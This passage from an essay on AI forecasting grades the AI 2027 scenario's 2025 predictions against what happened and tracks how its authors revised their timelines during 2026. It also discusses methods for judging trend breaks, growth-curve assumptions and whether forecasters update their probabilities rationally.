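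FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the forecast of when superhuman coders would arrive, expected them to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. AI 2027 follows a single timetable, so it can't show this disagreement.

Many readers took the year in the title for a prediction. When Kokotajlo gave a later date in November 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, which calls the scenario a work of fiction and complains that American officials took it seriously. Marcus also thinks there is only a very small chance that events will go exactly as described, which is true of any detailed scenario. Kokotajlo explained the later date in a post on X, quoted in The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, writing that "our timelines were longer than 2027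 when we published". This is accurate, but he and his co-authors share some of the blame for the confusion because they put a year in the title and called the story their best guess.

### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026 the authors compared the story with the events of its first nine months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means that reality kept up with the story, and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. For a value that both eventually reach, the calculation is in essence

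pace = time the scenario took / time reality took

In the scenario, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, about two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after publication, which on these dates alone is about a third of the scenario's pace. The table shows some other comparisons.

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
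| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, mid-2025 | 85%, from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months between the top American companies |
| Use of personal-assistant agents | Not widespread | Not widespread |

Programming scores rose by 2.5 points rather than the predicted 13, while revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Averaged across categories of prediction, progress ran at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace, which the project rounded to about 65%. Most predictions without numbers were on schedule.

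That average depends on how the graders group the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which grew mostly as predicted, so weighting every prediction equally raises the mean pace to 75% and the median to 84%. The graders preferred to average by category because they cared more about what AI could do than about the hardware. That preference is reasonable, but it lowers the result by ten percentage points or more.

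Uplift scored lowest, at 17%. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, one of the authors said that this mostly reflected a change of mind about how large uplift had been at the start. After they wrote the story, METR published a trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them, and the authors later lowered their estimate for early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was therefore about what they had originally assumed for the beginning, so uplift seemed almost a year behind the story's prediction even though it had grown.

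The time horizon had two scores because the authors had shared a graph that contained an error. METR's 80% horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph. A scenario with fixed text can still be ambiguous in this way if the numbers behind it are inconsistent.

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo used 75%. The published figures don't separate real progress since February from the effect of changes in the grading. The graders had dropped older predictions about computing power and the programming scores for mid-2025, which were one of the story's worst misses. They had also divided uplift into public and internal versions. A different way of averaging the February data had already given 75%.

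The story's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well, but the next one did not. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and concentrates computing power on them, and the graders saw no sign of this. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the security level the story gives OpenBrain. They found support for the smaller claim that Chinese models would be about six months behind, since one index showed a gap of seven months.

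The authors assessed their own work. Sarma and colleagues recommend that people independent of the forecasters test influential models, and say the field lacks such checks. Anyone can attempt one for *AI 2027* because its predictions are public and dated. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outsider's review of the mid-2025 predictions, found progress only about a month behind the scenario. The review acknowledges that it covered the easiest predictions, and its assessment was more generous than the authors' own for the same period.

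### What a pace of 75% does to a date

The scenario starts in April 2025, or 2025.25, and has AI taking over programming at the start of 2027. Reality needs longer to cover the same 1.75 years of the story:

new date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.58

That is about the beginning of August 2027, seven months later than in the story. A prediction for October 2025 would move by only two months, because the delay is proportional to the time since publication. The table applies the same calculation to other paces and to the arrival of superintelligence, taking the story's date for that as the very end of 2027.

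| Pace | AI takes over programming | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would take about a year and a half to go from programming to superintelligence, instead of one year. This assumes that the 2025 pace, relative to the scenario, will hold for later stages. A shortage of computing power could slow progress further, and the project moved its February dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Feedback between AI and AI research could instead speed progress up. If uplift is the part of the scenario furthest behind schedule, stretching the whole timeline by one average could give the wrong date even if the average is accurate.

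### What the fixed dates make possible

The scenario could be graded only because its claims had dates. A forecaster who says every year that AI will automate programming in about three years is never shown to be wrong, because the date keeps moving. Readers could compare the old versions, but each would contain only one prediction, about an event that hasn't happened. The scenario makes many smaller predictions that come due earlier.

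These predictions also show which parts of a worldview have failed. AI 2027 was roughly right about revenue, too optimistic about programming scores and wrong about China. A single median for automated programming combines all of these assumptions, so it doesn't show which ones were wrong.

Critics can also respond with dated predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a critic who thinks the scenario is "way off", predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself and nothing particularly scary will have happened. The first prediction directly contradicts the scenario, though "scary" is hard to score.

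Several of the scenario's predictions can be tested soon. Its underlying model implies an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's figure for the Mythos preview in May was 3 hours 6 minutes, so the horizon would have to double more than five times in under eight months. In the scenario, the leading company also earns $55 billion a year and is valued at $2.5 trillion in 2026. The authors still doubted that the 2026 results would settle whether the scenario's rapid progress would begin in 2027.

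Fixed predictions lose some of their usefulness with age. The story has no predictions for the tests its authors now consider most informative, except the time horizon, because the others did not exist in April 2025. Even a clearly wrong prediction may be weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* advises forecasters as a group against changing their views much after overestimating some benchmark scores. It points out that people who expect the same scores can still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they differ on how much the scores mean.

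### The medians that moved both ways

The authors revised their forecasts but left the story unchanged. They later settled on a milestone called the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The table gives the median dates.

| Forecast as of | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Before the April 2026 update | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
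| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast moved later during 2025, then moved about two years earlier in less than a year. Such reversals might be a sign that a forecaster revises too much, but one reversal is not enough to test for that.

The dates are not perfectly comparable, because until August the project had not settled whether to forecast what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. It then chose the second, so a government pause on AI development would not make its later forecasts wrong.

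Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and mostly the same data, but in August their medians were still more than two years apart. The AI Futures Project lists where their model settings differ. It guesses that the biggest difference outside the model is "vibes", since Kokotajlo finds it intuitive that progress in programming agents will lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028 and Lifland doesn't. A single new result is unlikely to resolve this difference in intuition.

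### New data and new assumptions in April 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives four reasons for the shift in April. The forecasters switched to METR's new task suite and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years of work to one.

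A simplified calculation shows how much the last change matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours. The assumptions are a 2,000-hour working year and steady exponential growth in the horizon.

| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.3 | 68 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.3 | 49 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.7 | 43 months |

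Faster growth moves the date about 18 months earlier, and the lower requirement moves it about 6 months earlier, a quarter of the total. Making the changes in the opposite order raises the requirement's share to about a third. These shares are only a guide, because growth speeds up in the real model, which gives earlier dates. Lifland's median moved about as much as Kokotajlo's, though the update lists no change to Lifland's requirement, which also suggests that the faster trend caused most of the shift.

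That part reflects more than new data, because METR's change of tasks had already shortened its estimated doubling time for the same AI models. The revised rate combines results from new models with a new way of measuring old ones, and the update doesn't separate the two.

Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because Opus 4.6 impressed him, but the same model had already raised the trend line. Counting it twice is legitimate if he saw abilities that its time horizon missed, such as better judgement on large projects. If he was reacting to the same success at long tasks that METR had measured, he gave one piece of evidence too much weight. Readers can't tell which, because he gave no written reason more specific than "impressiveness".

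### An older model and the input that failed

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors model raised the same problem on a longer timescale. In 2020 she estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI capable of transforming the economy, using comparisons with the human brain and evolution. She then estimated when somebody could afford that computation, given the price of computing, the money available and improvements in algorithms. Her median was about 2050. By 2022 she had moved it to about 2040, though she kept the same framework.

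A reader's comment beneath the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by Scott Alexander on how Cotra's inputs held up. Alexander says she came fairly close on spending and the price of computing, which he considers an achievement because it required anticipating the data-centre boom. But he says she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, when the actual rate was about 200%.

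If efficiency grows 30% a year, the same hardware does 3.7 times as much after five years, compared with 243 times as much if efficiency triples each year (200% growth). These results differ by a factor of about 65, which is larger than most plausible errors in the other inputs over that period.

Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of one image-recognition task, and she had said she was least sure of this input. Later research found that measured progress in algorithms can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and hard ones. Updating the hardware prices every year would not have helped much, because the estimate that needed correcting came from an unrepresentative task. Alexander credits the blogger Nostalgebraist with seeing early that an elaborate model can depend almost entirely on one or two guesses.

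### The dispute over the growth curve

In the model behind *AI 2027*, the guess that attracted most criticism was the shape of the growth curve. The forum writer titotal, who also objected to LEAP's vote shares, attacked it in a long critique in 2025. Many of the model's runs assumed that growth was superexponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *D* months, then *n* doublings take

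*D* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

With *D* at 5 months, the results differ greatly from steady exponential growth.

| Doublings needed | Steady growth | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 months | 33 months |
| 20 | 100 months | 44 months |
| No limit | Never | 50 months |

Starting with a horizon about a thousand times shorter adds ten doublings. That delays the forecast by 50 months under steady growth, but by only 11 on the accelerating curve. On that curve, the horizon becomes infinite within 50 months wherever it starts, so the forecast depends on the assumption about acceleration and hardly at all on what AI can do now. titotal argued that neither the historical data nor the reasoning offered for it adequately supported that assumption.

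AI 2027 bases its case for acceleration on the goal of an AI that could do any programming task, however long. That AI would have an infinite time horizon, which steady exponential growth never reaches, so the curve must bend upward at some point if such an AI is possible. This is a good argument that growth will accelerate eventually, but it doesn't establish whether the acceleration has begun or why each doubling should be 10% faster.

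The AI Futures Project has since moved some way towards its critics. It now counts the dispute over the curve among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons, because different views of the curve produce vastly different dates. In its newer model, growth looks exponential for some time and then accelerates as the automated coder approaches. The original model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland already distrusted it enough to put his own median at 2030, which he now thinks looks closer to the truth.

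### Three methods in August 2026

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) adds two methods meant to depend less on the curve. One is based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version of the uplift method, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median settings are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder.

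Going from 2 − 1 to 20 − 1 is a nineteenfold increase, or about 4.2 doublings. These take 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the full model's median, delays the date by less than four months. The date is more sensitive to present uplift than to this requirement, and present uplift is hard to measure.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Automated coder |
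|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper end of METR's estimates, which METR thinks are too low | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's survey of its staff in April | September 2027 |

A reader raised a more basic objection in the comments: AI might make programmers many times faster and still be useless without them, so speed-ups may be poor evidence that a company could dismiss all its programmers. The full model is meant to address this with an estimate of the share of programming tasks AI can do alone, but that estimate is based largely on the same speed-ups.

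All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident as a result. He had guessed the settings without first calculating what they implied. The forecasters concede that their existing views may still have biased them subconsciously. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the same person chooses the uncertain numbers in each. Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, instead thought his version of the model was too confident, and cut its 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

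The ranges were very wide. Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

### The return to 2027

The forecasts changed again on 10 November 2026, because METR's report on Anthropic had attributed perhaps 80% of the company's recent acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario had scored worst on this measure, AI uplift, in February. Uplift was now the reason to think the scenario might be too slow, although progress was behind schedule by another measure.

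The forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, because a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all mental work before 2028.

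The evidence was unlikely under the forecasters' model. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the probability of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. They updated the forecast by discarding the simulated futures that did not match METR's estimate, without changing the model itself. In the remaining futures, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Adding a second condition, an acceleration of 1.2 in May 2026, made the median date later.

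Filtering is a form of Bayes' rule, and it has the same weakness described earlier for a set of scenarios when none fits well. Out of 1,000 simulated futures, fewer than 40 would have reached the required acceleration, and those have unusual settings. Those settings may be right, but the model may also lack something that explains the acceleration. In that case, the remaining simulations match November for the wrong reason and would predict February poorly. The forecasters looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain mistakes.

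Their simpler methods gave later dates than the filtered model. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating from staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. These methods share much of their evidence, but they show that the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the filtered runs.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings before he became doubtful. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that evidence from inside Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect slow progress usually think AI will stall later, for instance because data are hard to collect in other fields, so faster AI research doesn't refute them. He also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration. The first objection applies mainly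 to the forecast of AI that surpasses experts in every field, while the second would weaken the forecast for AI research too.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the recent forecast updates were in the right direction but late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their acceleration for months, and he worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027. Naam objects to both the original scenario and the updates because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real research tasks has grown far more slowly than the scenario's curve implied.

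## How each kind is tested, and when a new trend should count

Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their dates three times in 2026 but never changed the story in *AI 2027*. A reader can check the story against events, but needs a different test to judge whether the revisions were sensible. The other five cases also need both tests, because in each one something stayed the same while something else changed.

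| Case | Held constant | Updated | How often | How tested | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate emissions | Every scenario, for all models | The whole set | About once a decade | Comparison with observed emissions | Readers treated an extreme scenario as a forecast |
| IEA solar outlooks | The sorting of futures by government action | Starting data, policies, some storylines | Yearly | Comparison of old editions with installations | Growth flattened just after each edition |
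| UK government AI scenarios | Target year, method, most of the uncertainties | Narratives and the ends of the scales | Once, after three years | Experts' checks for consistency | The same score came to mean more capable AI |
| LEAP panel | Scenario text, tied to human work in 2025 | Panelists' forecasts | Monthly surveys, few repeated questions so far | Repeat answers from the same people | Early reports read vote shares as probabilities |
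| AI time horizons | The exponential form | Starting point, growth rate, sometimes the tasks | As new models appear | The next measurements | Projections differ 31-fold with the window |
| AI 2027 | The story and its dates | The forecasters' medians and model settings | Several times a year | Grading of dated claims | Progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the story's pace |

### Checking a fixed set

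A fixed set of scenarios fails most clearly when events fall outside its range. Solar power fell outside the range of edition after edition of the IEA's outlook, each of which was fixed at publication. Emissions growth after 2000 stayed within the range of the SRES scenarios, though above most of them.

Coverage means little unless the checker also considers how wide the range is. A set of scenarios that runs from a complete stall to superintelligence will cover almost anything AI does by 2030. The checker should also check combinations of variables. Suppose one scenario has very capable AI with few users, and another has weak AI with many. If AI turns out to be both capable and widely used, each variable is within its range, but neither scenario describes the result.

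The scenarios also have to diverge early enough for people to tell which one is happening. Scenario writers can shorten the wait by choosing indicators that will soon differ between scenarios. Sarma and colleagues propose five areas to watch: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, spending on computing power, and capabilities that matter to national security. They link each area to a question on which forecasters disagree. For instance, the share of AI research that AI can do bears on whether AI will speed up its own development, and productivity statistics bear on how quickly the economy will change.

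Dated claims can be tested most precisely, but only while the measure they use still distinguishes between models. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was hard for AI in 2020, when GPT-3 scored about 43%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, and Sarma and colleagues report that many leading models have since scored in the high 80s. Forecasters with different views would now almost all predict a similar best MMLU score for 2027, so a claim about that score would be a poor test of those views.

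People can also make a forecast come true by acting on it. The semiconductor industry built Moore's law into its planning, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The accuracy of such a forecast is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood what was driving the trend.

### Scoring a conditioned forecast against a simple rule

If a forecaster always updates by the same procedure, an analyst can test that procedure with hindcasts. The errors need a comparison, because a 10% error is excellent for some quantities and terrible for others. The usual baselines are a forecast of no change and an extension of the current trend. A simple skill score is

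skill = 1 − (error of the method / error of the baseline)

A perfect method scores 1, a method no better than the baseline scores 0, and a worse one has a negative score.

The growth rates of carbon dioxide emissions given earlier provide two examples. At the end of 1998, extending the 0.6% growth of the preceding years would have given a forecast 24% too low for 2012. A forecast of no change would have been 30% too low, so extending the trend has a skill of 0.2. At the end of 2012, extending the 2.6% growth of the boom would have given a forecast 11.2% too high for 2018, while a forecast of no change would have been 4.7% too low. The skill here is 1 − (11.2 / 4.7), or −1.4. The same method looks slightly useful or quite harmful depending on the starting year, so a hindcast needs many starting years. Farmer and Lafond, for example, made thousands of forecasts from old price data.

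Nobody can check forecasts of AGI's arrival against the outcome, because AGI has not arrived. Older predictions give little reason for confidence. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions about AI timelines and, as Sarma and colleagues report, could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed.

### What a 2022 tournament got wrong

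Some forecasts of nearer events have been checked against outcomes. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to advances AI later made.

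| Result | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures. But faster progress in language models raised all four together, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four. Part of the surprise on MMLU might be an artefact, because GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that it could guess missing answer options on that test 57% of the time. The Olympiad sets new problems every year, so leaked questions can't explain the gold medal.

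The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines did.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat either simple rule, predicting no change or extending the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, and there was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, though it did not beat the trend rule.

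The institute had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose views of the distant future deserved more trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of catastrophic risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A good or bad score on the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027* is therefore little evidence about whose date for superintelligence is right. Short-run accuracy may still matter to long-run judgement, because only 38 questions had answers, and many were about slow-moving quantities, which are poor practice for forecasting a sudden change.

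More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and subject experts 9%.

### How much a probability should move

A forecaster who revises a probability every month might be learning quickly or chasing noise. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) presents a way to tell the two apart without knowing the right probability at any point.

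They define two quantities. If a forecaster gives an event the probabilities *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

movement = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)² + (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² + …

uncertainty = *p*(1 − *p*)

Uncertainty is greatest when the forecast is 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A rational forecaster may change their mind a lot, but must on average become correspondingly surer.

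The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

If a rational forecaster expected their next probability to be higher or lower than the present one, they would already have changed it. The average of *q* is therefore *p*, and the right-hand side averages zero.

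For example, a forecast of the chance that two coin tosses will both be heads starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0%. If it is heads, the probability rises to 50%, then goes to 100% or 0% after the second toss.

| First toss | Path | Movement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 25% → 0% | 0.0625 | 50% |
| Heads | 25% → 50% → 0% or 100% | 0.3125 | 50% |

Average movement is 0.1875. Initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, which is also 0.1875, and it always falls to zero by the end.

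Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 40% chance of happening by 2035, raises it to 60% the next quarter, and keeps alternating between the two for three years. Twelve changes of 20 points make a movement of 0.48. Uncertainty is 0.24 at both 40% and 60%, so it hasn't fallen. Movement is already twice the 0.24 that a rational forecaster would expect over the whole life of the question.

A rational forecaster could still show this pattern after an unlucky run of contradictory news. Augenblick and Rabin also derive a limit on how often this can happen. Under that limit, an observer looking only at this question would need to see 66 such changes, which would take more than 16 years, to reject rationality at the usual 5% level. The limit assumes the worst case, and Augenblick and Rabin believe the true threshold is a good deal lower. An observer who pools many questions can test for rationality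 sooner. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a total movement of at least 3, which is equivalent to 75 changes of 20 points. Questions about AI provide less evidence than their number suggests, though, because one new model can change the forecasts for all of them.

In the 2019 working paper behind the article, Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the fall in uncertainty. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, so the habit seems lasting. Rounding and careless reporting could produce some excess movement, but only implausibly large errors would produce 20%. Prices on a large sports betting market came close to the rational balance once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations.

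The test misses some mistakes. At 50% the factor (2*p* − 1) is zero, so no change from there can count as excessive. Someone who updates perfectly on a false model of the world can also pass, as can someone who ignores most of the news and looks once a year. The test therefore favours updates that are the right size for what the forecaster has learned, regardless of how often they are made.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) used a controlled experiment and data from betting and financial markets to show that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If AI forecasters do the same, they will revise their forecasts too far after a single noisy benchmark result and not far enough after several years of consistent results.

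### Why dates need a different test

Most AI forecasters publish dates rather than probabilities, and the test does not carry over directly because dates have no fixed range, like 0 to 100%, against which to judge the size of a change. Augenblick and Rabin prove that, without further information, a rational forecaster could produce any sequence of expected values, so an observer testing expected dates also needs their variance. For a rational forecaster, the expected squared movement of the expected date must equal the expected fall in that variance.

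Forecasters usually publish medians, which this result doesn't cover. A median can move in a predictable direction even when the forecaster has made no error. Suppose a technology has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2040, and the forecaster is about to learn which. The median is 2027 now. It has a 60% chance of staying there and a 40% chance of jumping to 2040, so on average it will shift later by about five years. The expected date is 2032.2 both before the news and on average after it.

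The forecasting site Metaculus has a much-quoted median of this kind for its question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), which has collected forecasts for over six years. The table shows the forecasts on several dates. A quarter of the probability lies before the lower quartile and a quarter after the upper one.

| Metaculus on | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
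|---|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | December 2025 | 21 October 2027 | March 2032 |
| 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | 19 April 2027 | June 2030 |
| 30 October 2025 | | 17 October 2027 | |
| 20 June 2026 | November 2026 | 23 June 2028 | March 2032 |
| 26 July 2026 | | 23 August 2028 | |

The median moved 16 months later between August 2025 and July 2026, but the figures don't support the conclusion that forecasters had come to think AI was progressing more slowly.

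With linear interpolation between its quartiles, the August 2025 forecast gave the system about a 34% chance of arriving before 20 June 2026. It had not arrived by then, so only the other 66% of the probability remained. The midpoint of that remainder is the old forecast's 67th percentile, which falls around the end of May 2029. A forecaster who had learned nothing else should therefore have moved the median from April 2027 to about the end of May 2029. The actual median in June 2026 was about 11 months earlier than that.

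The forecasts are easier to compare as probabilities than as dates. In August 2025 the community gave a 75% chance of arrival by 5 June 2030. By June 2026 this had fallen to about 63%, close to the 62% that the August forecast implied given no arrival in the meantime. But the chance of arrival within the next two years was higher than the August forecast implied. That might be because new models were impressive, or because some people made a prediction long ago and never came back to remove the dates that had passed.

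The median also depends on a peculiar definition. As The Decoder describes it, a single system must, among other things, solve the math section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game Montezuma's Revenge. Someone also has to test the system and announce the result, so a forecaster might move the date later because no company seems interested in the video game.

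None of this shows that the community revises sensibly. The Decoder reported an earlier swing in which the same median moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. A change of more than 16 years looks excessive, but nobody can say by how much without knowing the forecast's variance before and after. Comparing medians from surveys that differ in wording or respondents doesn't help either. Sarma and colleagues note that different framings of one definition of advanced AI can shift experts' estimates by 10 to 15 years. A forecaster who wants others to test their revisions should publish the probability of arrival by the same few dates each time.

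### How much old data to keep after a break

A test for excessive revision applies to forecasts people have already made. When a trend seems to have changed, the forecaster first has to decide how much past data to use in estimating the new one. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that discarding all the data from before the break is often a mistake.

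Old data pull the estimate towards the old rate, which is a bias. New data alone are free of that bias but few in number, so noise affects the estimate more. Suppose the growth rate changed by *δ*, and the forecaster averages *a* observations from before the change and *b* from after it. If each has independent noise with standard deviation *σ*, the expected squared error of the estimated rate is

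(*δa* / (*a* + *b*))² + *σ*² / (*a* + *b*)

The first term is the squared bias, which grows with *a*. The second is the variance, which shrinks.

METR's doubling times suggest realistic sizes for a change in the growth rate. A doubling time of 207 days means 0.44 doublings a quarter, 131 days means 0.70, and 89 days means 1.03. Moving from the slowest rate to the middle one therefore adds about 0.25 doublings a quarter, and moving to the fastest adds about 0.6. The table shows the typical error in the estimated rate (the square root of the formula), assuming four quarters of data since the change and an invented noise level of 0.4 doublings a quarter.

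| Older quarters included | Change of 0.25 | Change of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

After the smaller change, the forecaster does best by keeping two quarters of data from the old regime, although those data are known to be out of date. After the larger change, keeping any old data makes the estimate worse.

Pesaran and Timmermann prove more general versions of this for regression models with a single break. More old data is worth keeping if the break is small, if there are few observations after it, or if the data became noisier at the break. Old data that is much noisier than the new data is usually not worth keeping. The proofs assume that no further break occurs in the forecast period and that the process generating the explanatory variables is unrelated to the noise. The second assumption often fails in practice.

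In reality the forecaster knows neither the size nor the date of the break. Pesaran and Timmermann offer two ways around this:

- The forecaster can try windows of several lengths, see which would have forecast the most recent observations best, and use that one. This may work well if the break is large and clear.
- The forecaster can average the forecasts from windows of different lengths, either equally or with more weight on those that have done better lately. This is likely to work better for small breaks.

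A forecaster who averages the projections doesn't have to decide whether a break occurred. From Claude Opus 4.5 to the end of 2027, the three windows gave 3.7, 5.9 and 8.6 doublings, or horizons of 70, 310 and 2,150 hours. The average number of doublings is about 6.1, which gives a horizon of about 360 hours. Averaging the hours instead would give about 840, because the fastest projection would dominate. Averaging the doublings is the more natural choice because the model describes growth in doublings.

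### Telling a break from noise

The most obvious evidence of a new trend is that it persists, and the same assumptions can be used to calculate how long it must do so. If the old rate is well known and quarterly noise is 0.4 doublings, a change of 0.6 exceeds two standard errors after two quarters. A change of 0.25 takes 11 quarters, almost three years. The wait is longer if the forecaster dated the break to the start of a fast stretch only after noticing it, because any noisy series contains some fast stretches.

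A trend can last for years and still end, as the post-1999 emissions boom did after some 13 years. A forecaster therefore also needs to know what is causing a change and have some idea of how long that cause will last. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a report by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, makes the related point that extrapolation becomes harder when the forces behind a trend change substantially. China could sustain its pace of coal plant construction only while its industry was expanding rapidly. Solar panels kept getting cheaper because each sale added to the experience that lowered prices, which led to more sales. In AI, growth in spending resembles the coal boom, while AI's contribution to AI research may resemble the feedback in solar. That is why forecasters argue so much about each one's share of the recent acceleration.

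Agreement between measures helps confirm a new trend if their errors are independent. METR's time horizons, Epoch's index and the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests all showed faster progress, but they share some kinds of task and cover many of the same models. Companies also train models to do well on tests in general, which could raise every score without an equal gain in ordinary work. A different type of measure, such as the time staff save on real projects, would add more evidence than another benchmark.

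The forecaster should also rule out a change in measurement, such as METR's new tasks of January 2026, as the cause of an apparent break in the trend. A break that appears only after such a change is weak evidence unless it also appears in the old series.

### A fixed reference set with moving weights and triggers

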